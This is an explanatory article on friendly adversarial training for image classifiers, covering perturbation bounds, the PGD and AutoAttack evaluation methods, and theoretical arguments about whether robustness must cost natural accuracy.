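# Friendly adversarial training and the trade-off between natural accuracy and adversarial robustness

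## What do natural accuracy and adversarial robustness measure?

Adversarial training prepares a neural network for small malicious changes to its inputs. While the network learns, an attack alters each training input in the most damaging way it can find, and the network learns from the altered version. Networks that go through this resist attack far better than ordinary ones, but they usually make more mistakes on inputs that nobody has touched. Friendly adversarial training is an attempt to reduce that cost by stopping the training attack soon after it succeeds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed the method and claimed that robustness need not compromise performance on natural data. (Their abbreviation, FAT, also stands for fast, free and federated adversarial training in other papers, which are different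 methods.)

Whether the claim holds depends a good deal on what you measure and against what. Almost all the evidence comes from image classifiers, which are networks that take a picture's pixel values and return one label from a fixed list.

### Adversarial examples and the ε-ball

The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda and moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007 on the scale that their classifier, GoogLeNet, used internally. That is about the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record, and a person cannot see it. The network labelled the altered copy a gibbon, according to the caption in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review that reprints the picture.

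Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that tiny changes can fool a classifier because their effects add up across many input values. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves all *n* values by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values. With an average weight of 0.1, a shift of 0.03 in each value moves the total by about 9, which can easily change the classifier's decision. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

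An adversarial example, then, is an input that someone has changed within a small bound in order to make the model misclassify it. To make "small" precise, most of this literature uses the maximum-change norm, written ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single value. The inputs open to the attacker form the ε-ball around the original input *x*:

$$\mathcal{B}_\epsilon[x]=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon\},\qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i|x'_i-x_i|.$$

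With two pixels, this "ball" is a square. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe it as a limit on how much each pixel can change, with no limit on how many pixels the attacker changes. The number ε, called the perturbation bound, can differ between training and testing, so papers write ε_train and ε_test.

The usual bound for small pictures is 8/255. An 8-bit file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A bound of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker change each red, green or blue value by at most 8 levels, so a red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128.

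Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, adopted a bound of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most experiments on friendly adversarial training. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Zhang and colleagues also used SVHN, a collection of photographed digits from house-number signs, with a tighter main test bound of 4/255. Such bounds are chosen so that no permitted change should alter the true label. A picture of a cat with every value moved by 8 levels, for example, still plainly shows a cat. The ball leaves out many other changes, such as a rotation or a large shift in colour, and Croce and colleagues accept that robustness inside it is necessary but not sufficient.

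### Two accuracies and one loss

Natural accuracy, also called clean or standard accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. If a network labels 8,730 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, its natural accuracy is 87.3%.

Robustness is harder to pin down. Ideally one would count the test inputs on which the model gives the right label at every point of the ε-ball:

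$$\text{true robust accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{1}\{f(x')=y_i\ \text{ for all } x'\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon[x_i]\}.$$

Here *f(x′)* is the label the model returns, *y_i* is the correct label, and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Since each image lies in its own ball, this figure cannot exceed natural accuracy. Nobody can compute it for networks of useful size, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Papers instead report, as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a named attack with a stated perturbation bound.

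Attacks and training both need something smoother than a count of right and wrong answers. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit and written *z_j*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the true class:

$$\ell=-\log p_y,\qquad p_y=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

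Cross-entropy loss is 0.11 when the model gives the right label a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The loss keeps growing as this probability falls, even after the predicted label is wrong, whereas accuracy cannot fall further on that picture. An attack that maximises cross-entropy will therefore keep lowering the right label's probability after the picture is misclassified.

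### Standard adversarial training and PGD

Ordinary, or natural, training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the average loss on unaltered inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{x'\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon[x_i]}\ \ell(f_\theta(x'),y_i).$$

In this formula, *f_θ(x′)* stands for the network's output scores. The inner maximum selects the permitted version of each picture with the highest loss, and the outer minimum selects the weights that give the lowest loss on those versions. Standard adversarial training does this in a loop. It draws a small batch of pictures, attacks each one using the current weights, and then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels. Each update makes the earlier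 adversarial examples out of date, so the attack runs again on the next pass.

For the attack, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from minimisation. Here the steps go up the loss.) One step is

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon[x]}\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^{(t)}}\ell(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient shows how the loss changes with each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then moves any value that has gone past the edge of the ball back to the edge. PGD-K means K such steps.

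A two-pixel picture can show the mechanism. Let *x* = (0.50, 0.40), with the true label "cat". The classifier computes a score *s* = 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂ − 0.5 and a cat probability *p* = 1/(1+e^(−s)), and answers "cat" when *p* is above 0.5. In this example, ε = 0.10 and α = 0.06, both much larger than in practice.

At the start *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.62, so the classifier is right. The gradient of the loss is (*p* − 1) × (10, −10), about (−3.8, +3.8), and its sign is (−1, +1). The first step therefore lowers the first pixel by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06, which gives (0.44, 0.46). Both values are within 0.10 of where they began, so the projection does not change them. The signs are the same at the new point, so the second step leads to (0.38, 0.52). Both pixels have now moved by 0.12, more than the 0.10 allowed, so the projection returns them to the edge of the ball, at (0.40, 0.50).

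| Point | Input | Score *s* | Probability of "cat" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.40) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| After step 1 | (0.44, 0.46) | −0.7 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| After step 2, projected | (0.40, 0.50) | −1.5 | 0.18 | 1.70 |

The predicted label was already wrong after the first step, but PGD kept running. Standard adversarial training would use the example in the last row, while friendly adversarial training would stop sooner.

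This loop may not solve the min-max problem. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the inner maximum can be used to reduce the worst-case loss if the function is smooth. Deep networks are not smooth in the required sense, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that attacks relying only on gradients would rarely do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist.

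### What the attacks do

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack used in the panda example, takes one step of full size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. On the two-pixel classifier, it reaches (0.40, 0.50) in one step, where PGD took two, because FGSM is exact for linear models. A deep network is nonlinear inside the ball, so a single step can miss the worst-case point.

PGD-20 takes twenty smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Zhang and colleagues ran it with a step size of 2/255 from a random starting point in the ball. In a straight line, twenty such steps would cover 40/255, five times the usual bound, so the attack has ample room to change direction.

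The C&W attack takes its name from Carlini and Wagner. Their original version looks for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label, by minimising the size of the change plus a penalty on the logits. Tests of robust accuracy usually borrow only the penalty, in the form

$$\max_{i\ne y} z_i - z_y,$$

and maximise it with PGD. (Zhang and colleagues used 30 steps and wrote C&W∞.) The expression is positive exactly when some wrong class outranks the true one, so it follows the model's decision more closely than cross-entropy does.

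AutoAttack is the usual standard today. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it from four attacks with fixed settings, so that no one has to tune anything for a particular defence:

- PGD on cross-entropy, with a step size that adjusts itself.
- The same self-adjusting PGD on a "difference of logits ratio" loss, which divides the gap between the true class and its rivals by another gap between logits.
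- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradients at all.

Each attack runs on the pictures that survived the ones before it, and a picture counts as robust only if all four fail.

The ratio in the second attack deals with a failure caused by the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 leaves every label the same but moves the softmax probabilities to almost exactly 0 or 1. For correctly classified pictures, the cross-entropy gradient then shrinks to zero in the computer's arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. The network looks robust to PGD even though it is as easy to fool as before.

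### Why a weak attack gives only an upper estimate

If an attack finds an adversarial example for an image, the model is not robust on that image. But an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so robust accuracy measured with any attack is at least as high as true robust accuracy, and usually higher. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues warn that these certified figures are often well below the true value, especially for networks that weren't trained with certification in mind.

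Mądry and colleagues published scores that show the size of the effect. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-7 and tested it with several attacks, all at 8/255 and with full access to its weights.

| Test of the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD-7 | 50.0% |
| C&W loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD-20 | 45.8% |

So a paper could truthfully report either 56% or 46% robust accuracy for the same network. Accuracy can be lower still under attacks stronger than PGD-20. A CIFAR-10 model from the same group had a published robust accuracy of 47.04%, but Croce and Hein measured 44.04% under AutoAttack.

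A three-point correction is mild compared with some others. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models, and AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For one CIFAR-10 model with 93.52% natural accuracy, the original paper had reported 31.4% robust accuracy. The first of AutoAttack's four attacks, PGD on cross-entropy, left the model at 89.48%, which would have made it look highly robust, but the second reduced its accuracy to zero.

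AutoAttack gives an upper estimate of robust accuracy too, so Croce and colleagues also list the lowest accuracy that any other attack has produced and invite attacks designed against a particular defence.

### Moving along the curve or improving it

Most adversarial training methods have a setting that exchanges one accuracy for the other. The training bound is the simplest: a smaller ε_train usually gives a network that does better on natural pictures and worse under attack. Running a method at several settings and plotting natural against robust accuracy gives a curve. Suppose that standard adversarial training produces these results under AutoAttack at 8/255 (the numbers are invented):

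| ε_train | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 90% | 42% |
| 6/255 | 87% | 47% |
| 8/255 | 84% | 50% |

A new method with 87% natural and 47% robust accuracy would only have moved along the trade-off curve, because the middle row has the same scores and lowering ε_train is enough to reach them. Compared only with the bottom row, the method would appear to gain three points in natural accuracy for a modest loss of robustness.

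If the new method had reached 87% natural accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, it would have improved the curve, because no setting of the old method comes close to both numbers. Intermediate results are harder to judge. A method with 88% natural accuracy and 47% robust accuracy also has three points less robust accuracy than the bottom row, but linear interpolation between the upper two rows gives the old method about 45.3% robust accuracy at 88% natural accuracy. The new method is then nearly two points better, provided the difference exceeds the variation between repeated training runs.

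Comparing a new method with a single baseline at its default setting can distinguish these cases only if the new method improves one accuracy without lowering the other. Even then, both methods must use the same network and training data and face the same attack. The choice of attack matters most when a defence happens to weaken the attack being used. A two-point gain under PGD-20 may disappear under AutoAttack, in which case the method has not moved the trade-off curve.

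Networks also differ in how accurate they are under natural training. ResNet-18, the smaller of the two designs common in this work, has 18 layers and shortcut connections that add the input of a block of layers to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Wide ResNet keeps the shortcuts and makes each layer several times wider. A name such as WRN-34-10 gives the depth, 34 layers, and the widening factor, 10. With natural training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reaches 93.02% accuracy and WRN-28-10 reaches 96.0%, according to reference figures collected in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Comparing training methods across these two networks would therefore attribute to the method about three points of natural accuracy that come from the network.

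### Two readings of "no trade-off"

The claim that a method makes a network robust without sacrificing natural accuracy needs a point of comparison, and there are two candidates.

On the weaker reading, a network trained with the method is at least as accurate on unaltered pictures as another adversarially trained model of similar robustness. This is a claim about the trade-off curve, and a better training recipe is enough to make it true. On the stronger reading, the robust network is as accurate on unaltered pictures as the same network after natural training, which would mean that gaining robustness doesn't reduce natural accuracy.

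The network in Mądry and colleagues' table reached 95.2% natural accuracy with natural training and 87.3% with adversarial training. A method that raised the second figure to 89% without changing robust accuracy would clearly improve on adversarial training, but its natural accuracy would still be about six points below that of natural training.

Papers on robustness tend to supply evidence for the first reading only. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with naturally trained ones because the original papers seldom do so. On average, the robust models were less accurate on every benchmark he examined. He also argues that someone who reads that a robust model has 84% natural accuracy cannot tell whether robustness lowered it by two points or ten, a difference that could decide whether they deploy the model.

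Zhang and colleagues wrote that robustness can be achieved "without compromising the natural generalization", which sounds like the stronger reading. But their main comparisons on Wide ResNet can support only the weaker reading, because they compare friendly adversarial training with other forms of adversarial training and include no naturally trained network.

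## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost about eight percentage points of natural accuracy when they replaced natural training with adversarial training. The classification problem itself may cause this loss, in which case no training method can avoid it. The cause could also be a shortage of training images, the type of classifier, or the way researchers define robustness. Theorems support each of these explanations, and they contradict one another less than the papers' titles suggest because they start from different assumptions.

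### A problem where the two goals conflict

The best-known argument for an unavoidable trade-off comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They invented a problem with two equally likely classes, *y* = −1 and *y* = +1, and *d* + 1 input values:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1).$$

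The first value is a strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time when *p* = 0.95. The other values are weak features. Each follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at a tiny value η for one class and at −η for the other.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. The sign of any one of them matches the label about 51% of the time. Their average has a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. To maximise natural accuracy alone, a classifier should therefore rely on the weak features.

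Suppose an attacker can change every value by up to ε = 0.06, which is 2η. Shifting each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 0.1%. The same attack cannot turn a strong feature of +1 into −1. Tsipras and colleagues call the strong feature robust and the weak ones non-robust. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% natural accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

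Their theorem covers everything between these two classifiers. If a classifier's natural accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the attacker has ε ≥ 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With *p* = 0.95 the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 1% natural error has at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit rises to 76% at 4% natural error and to 95% at 5%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

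You can get the 19% by counting. Of 10,000 inputs, the strong feature is right on 9,500 (the large group) and wrong on 500 (the small group), and a natural error of 1% allows 100 mistakes. When the attacker reverses the weak features of an input from the large group, it looks exactly like an unaltered input of the opposite class from the small group. The classifier therefore labels it correctly only as often as it makes mistakes in the small group. If all 100 mistakes are in the small group, that rate is 20%, so the classifier is right on 1,900 of the 9,500 attacked inputs, or 19% of all 10,000. It mislabels all 500 attacked inputs from the small group, because they now look like inputs from the large group, where it makes no mistakes. Moving some of the 100 mistakes to the large group would lower the number of attacked inputs it labels correctly.

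The argument holds for any training algorithm, sample size or type of classifier, so neither more data nor a bigger network would remove the trade-off. It does require that the strong feature be imperfect (*p* < 1) and that the attacker be able to fully reverse the weak features' correlation with the label (ε ≥ 2η). If the strong feature were always right, a classifier using it alone would have perfect natural and robust accuracy.

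### Non-robust features in real pictures

Whether photographs resemble this problem is a separate question. Tsipras and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 at several bounds and, in 2018, measured these accuracies (each robust accuracy is for an attack with the same bound as in training):

| ε_train | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (natural training) | 92.20% | – |
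| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

They also tried filling half of each training batch with unaltered pictures. At 8/255, this raised natural accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%, which looks like movement along the trade-off curve. The pattern fits their theory, but a shortage of data would produce similar results, so we can't identify the cause from these numbers.

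*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) briefly describes an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that gives more direct evidence for non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues made adversarial examples aimed at a wrong class, labelled them with that class and trained a network on them. The network then classified unaltered pictures correctly. The training labels were wrong to a person, so the network must have learned from the tiny perturbations, which must contain patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs.

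Non-robust features do not always help, however. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a naturally trained ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered photographs from ImageNet. The natural network was right and the robust network wrong on 5,002 pictures, while the reverse was true on 2,140, so the robust network was 5.7 points less accurate overall. When the researchers filtered out fine detail, the natural network got 31.8% of the 2,140 right, which suggests that the fine detail had misled it. Some recovery was likely anyway, because they had selected pictures that this network got wrong, but the result suggests that a network could lose some non-robust features and become more accurate.

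### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that image benchmarks lack the overlap between classes on which the impossibility argument depends. They took every training picture, searched the training set for the closest picture with a different label, and recorded the distance in the maximum-change norm. Then they did the same for every test picture, again searching the training set. The smallest distances they found were these:

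| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Closest pair within training set | Closest test–training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a few grouped classes) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Two ε-balls can overlap only if their centres are within 2ε of each other. On CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 3.4 times that far apart. At least one of their 8-bit colour values differs by 54 levels, while the attacker can change each value by up to 8. On SVHN, the closest pair is only about 1.5 times 2ε apart, and Yang and colleagues reached that figure only after removing three bad examples out of 73,257, including a duplicated picture with conflicting labels. They also found a few duplicated or very noisy pictures in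 Restricted ImageNet.

They call a distribution *r*-separated if pictures from different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, and prove that every *r*-separated distribution has a classifier with perfect natural accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at radius *r*. The classifier gives each class *i* the score

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big),$$

where 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all possible pictures in class *i*, and returns the class with the smallest score. An attacked cat picture is at most ε from the set of cats, because it started there. By the triangle inequality, it is at least 2*r* − ε from every other class. If the whole distribution were as well separated as the CIFAR-10 training set, an attacked cat would be at most 0.031 from the cats and at least 0.181 from everything else, so the classifier would always be right. The scores also change gradually, by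 at most 1/*r* per unit of distance, a property called local Lipschitzness.

The proof relies on the complete set of possible cat pictures, which nobody has. A learner has only 5,000 of them, and separation does not guarantee that a new cat picture is closer to one of those than to some training picture of a dog. Separation in the maximum-change norm is also quite easy to satisfy. A difference of 54 levels in one of 3,072 values is enough to put two pictures 0.212 apart, and two photographs of different cats can easily differ by that much. The measured distances therefore show that an accurate and robust classifier exists for these pictures, but give little indication of how to find it.

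Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements come from finite datasets and so cannot establish perfect accuracy over the underlying distribution. They argue that if some images of cats and dogs lie close together, such pairs must be too rare to appear in the test sets. They also built proof-of-concept networks to show that a neural network can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

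Tsipras and colleagues had considered the objection that people are both accurate and robust. They replied that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use brittle features that people ignore. They added that even if a perfect classifier exists, current models may rely on non-robust features for their accuracy, and will lose some of it when training makes those features unusable. This weaker claim is compatible with what Yang and colleagues proved.

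Training results support a distinction between whether a classifier that is both robust and accurate exists and whether training finds it. In their 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues compared accuracy on training and test images. One of their methods, TRADES, adds a penalty to the natural loss, weighted by β, for predictions that change under perturbation. Dropout, in the last row, switches off random parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising examples. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.031.

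| Training on CIFAR-10 | Natural, training set | Natural, test set | Robust, training set | Robust, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 96.6% | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% |

Standard adversarial training came close to the promised accurate and robust classifier on its training images, with 99.8% natural and 93.5% robust accuracy. On new images, natural accuracy fell by 16 points and robust accuracy by 50. Dropout reduced the robust gap from 43 points to 26 and improved both test accuracies, but natural accuracy was still about nine points lower than with natural training. On SVHN, dropout brought the best robust method to 95.2% natural accuracy, compared with 96.7% for natural training.

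Training methods have improved since then, but the gap remains. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Alignment* that robust models are often less accurate than naturally trained ones, which agrees with Bunzel's comparison from the same year.

### Robustness needs more examples

A 50-point gap between accuracy on training and test pictures suggests a shortage of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues had already found nearly the same gap on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), where they also proved that robust learning can require far more examples than natural learning.

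In their main model, each input *x* is its class's mean plus noise, drawn from 𝒩(*y*θ\*, σ²*I*), where θ\* is an unknown vector with *d* coordinates of typical size 1. The noise in each coordinate is much larger, with σ proportional to *d*^(1/4). The classifier is linear, and its weights are the average of *n* training examples, each multiplied by its label. One example is enough for natural error below 1%, however large *d* is, because the random errors in the weights mostly cancel when the classifier adds up thousands of coordinates.

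Under attack they don't cancel. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier, every weight adds ε times its absolute size to the attacker's shift, noise included. To keep the shift below the true signal, the learner has to average away the noise in the individual weights. Averaging *n* examples divides the noise by √*n*, so the learner needs *n* to be about ε²σ², and since σ² is proportional to √*d*,

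$$n\ \approx\ \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

up to constants. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples suffice when ε is below a constant, and that one example is enough only for ε up to about *d*^(−1/4). They also proved that no learning algorithm of any kind can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√*d* / log *d* examples, the expected robust error is close to 50%, which is no better than always returning the same label. At a fixed ε, an input with 100 times as many values needs about ten times as many examples for robustness and no more for natural accuracy.

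With enough examples, the same classifier does well on both measures, so this isn't a trade-off in the sense of the first theorem. But the result explains how a dataset can be large enough for natural accuracy and too small for robustness. Experiments by Schmidt and colleagues on subsets of SVHN fit this explanation, since natural accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy reached its maximum as they added training pictures.

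The classes in this model overlap, but robust learning can require extra examples even when classes are separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers distributions for which some linear classifier has no robust error. The number of examples needed for robust learning on these distributions can grow with the dimension, while the number needed for natural accuracy doesn't. The result covers only linear classifiers, and the attack radius is the same *r* at which the data are separable, so it may not carry over to CIFAR-10, where the gap between classes is several times the attack radius.

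### How correct extra examples can reduce accuracy

A shortage of data explains why robustness is hard to learn, but not why adversarial training would reduce natural accuracy, since the extra examples are correctly labelled and might be expected to help. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) found a mechanism for this reduction in linear regression, in a setting with noiseless labels and a predictor that is perfectly accurate and robust.

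Their simplest example has three input coordinates. With numbers chosen for illustration, suppose the true rule is θ\* = (2, 0, 2), so the correct answer for an input *x* is 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₃. The learner has one training example, *x* = (0, 0, 1), with answer 2. Infinitely many rules fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest weights, which is (0, 0, 2). This preference for small weights stands in for whatever leads a large network to one of the many solutions that fit its training data.

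We now add the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 2, just as an adversarial example keeps the label of the original. The first two weights must add up to 2, and the smallest-weight solution splits that total evenly, giving (1, 1, 2). This moves the first weight from 0 to 1, closer to its true value of 2, but it also moves the second from its true value of 0 to 1.

| | Learned rule | Error in 1st weight | Error in 2nd weight | Average squared error |
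|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example only | (0, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 4λ₁ |
| With the extra example | (1, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 | λ₁ + λ₂ |

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the average squares of the first and second coordinates in natural data (assuming the coordinates are uncorrelated), so they measure how much an error in each weight matters. If λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the extra example reduces the error from 4 to 2. If λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, it raises the error from 4 to 11, because the learner treats all weights alike when it keeps them small, even though an error in the second weight adds ten times as much to the test error as the same error in the first.

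Raghunathan and colleagues prove the general version. The change in natural error from adding the extra examples depends on two vectors. One, *v*, is the part of the true rule that the extra examples newly reveal, and the other, *w*, is the part that remains unknown. With Σ as the covariance of the inputs (here, the matrix with λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ on its diagonal),

$$L_{\text{natural}}-L_{\text{augmented}}=v^{\top}\Sigma v+2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v .$$

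The first term is the benefit of learning something new and is never negative. The second can be negative when learning *v* changes the learner's predictions in directions it has not yet learned. In the example, *v* = (1, 1, 0) and *w* = (1, −1, 0), so with λ₂ = 10 the first term is 11 and the second is −18. The total is −7, which matches the increase from 4 to 11.

The damage requires *w* to be nonzero, so it disappears once the training examples determine the whole rule. Raghunathan and colleagues then trained networks on different amounts of CIFAR-10 and found that adversarial training's natural accuracy came closer to that of natural training as the number of labelled pictures grew. They take this as a sign that the trade-off might vanish with infinite data, which is an extrapolation from at most 50,000 pictures. (They also prove that a method using additional unlabelled inputs removes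 the trade-off in the linear case.)

In apparent conflict with this, Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training sometimes raised natural accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it only as the dataset grew. Both patterns can occur in theoretical work by Min and colleagues (2020), which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss. As examples accumulate, the gap first widens and then closes if perturbations are small, but it never closes if they are large enough to change the true label.

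Linear regression is very different from a deep network trained with PGD, and nobody can calculate *v* and *w* for ResNet-18. But the example shows that adversarial training can reduce natural accuracy even when every training label is correct and a perfect robust predictor is available.

### How flexible the classifier is

The type of classifier can also create a conflict. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues consider inputs whose values are all either −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for natural accuracy. A classifier that first replaces each value with its sign does not need the extra examples, because an attacker with ε below 1 cannot change any sign, so this step removes the whole perturbation. MNIST pictures are almost black and white, which helps to explain why robustness came much sooner on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

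Nakkiran (2019) described a problem in which no linear classifier could have both low natural error and low robust error. He proposed more generally that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and that natural accuracy falls because the available classifiers are not complex enough.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, released in October 2026, considered the opposite extreme. They study problems with two classes and allow any classifier at all, so that the classifier can assign any measurable region of the input space to class 1. Without an attacker, the best choice is the Bayes classifier *A*₀, which picks the more probable class at every point. With an attacker of size ε, some other region *A*_ε minimises the robust error. Their theorem bounds the distance between the two:

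$$d(A_\varepsilon,A_0)\ \le\ \begin{cases} C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the boundary of } A_0 \text{ may have corners,}\\[2pt] C_1\,\varepsilon & \text{if the boundary of } A_0 \text{ is smooth.}\end{cases}$$

"Geometric accuracy" refers to this distance, known as the Hausdorff distance. It is the greatest distance from any point in either region to the nearest point in the other. The theorem applies to this distance within a bounded part of the space. A small value means that the robust classifier's decision boundary is close to the Bayes boundary everywhere, so the two classifiers disagree only near that boundary.

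A one-dimensional example illustrates the smooth bound. Let two classes follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and +1, and let the class at +1 be four times as common. The Bayes classifier's threshold is −0.693. Against an attacker with ε = 0.1, the best threshold is −0.770, a shift of 0.077. With ε = 0.05 the shift is 0.036, so halving ε roughly halves it. Natural accuracy changes far less, falling by under 0.1 of a percentage point at ε = 0.1, because the two classes are almost equally likely close to the Bayes boundary and choosing either one there gives nearly the same accuracy.

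The theorem needs several conditions besides freedom in the choice of classifier. The class densities must be continuous, and close to the Bayes boundary the difference between them must grow at least in proportion to the distance from it. This excludes problems where the two densities are nearly equal over a wide area. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(*d*+2)), which is useless for images because with *d* = 3,072 input values and ε = 0.031 it is 0.999, while √ε is 0.18. The new exponents do not depend on the dimension, although the constants *C*₀ and *C*₁ typically do.

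Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite data, but the number of examples it requires grows like 1/ε raised to a power of at least 3*d*/2. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, that number has about 6,900 digits. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that small perturbations need not force the ideal robust classifier far from the ideal natural one, but it gives almost no indication of how well a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images can do.

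The main impossibility theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies to every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear ones. Only a second theorem, about what training finds, is limited to linear classifiers. The two papers are still consistent because they cover different cases. The bounds of Morris and colleagues are informative when ε is small compared with the scale on which the class densities change. In the problem invented by Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature takes only the values −1 and +1, so it has no continuous density, and ε is as large as the distance between the class centres in each weak feature.

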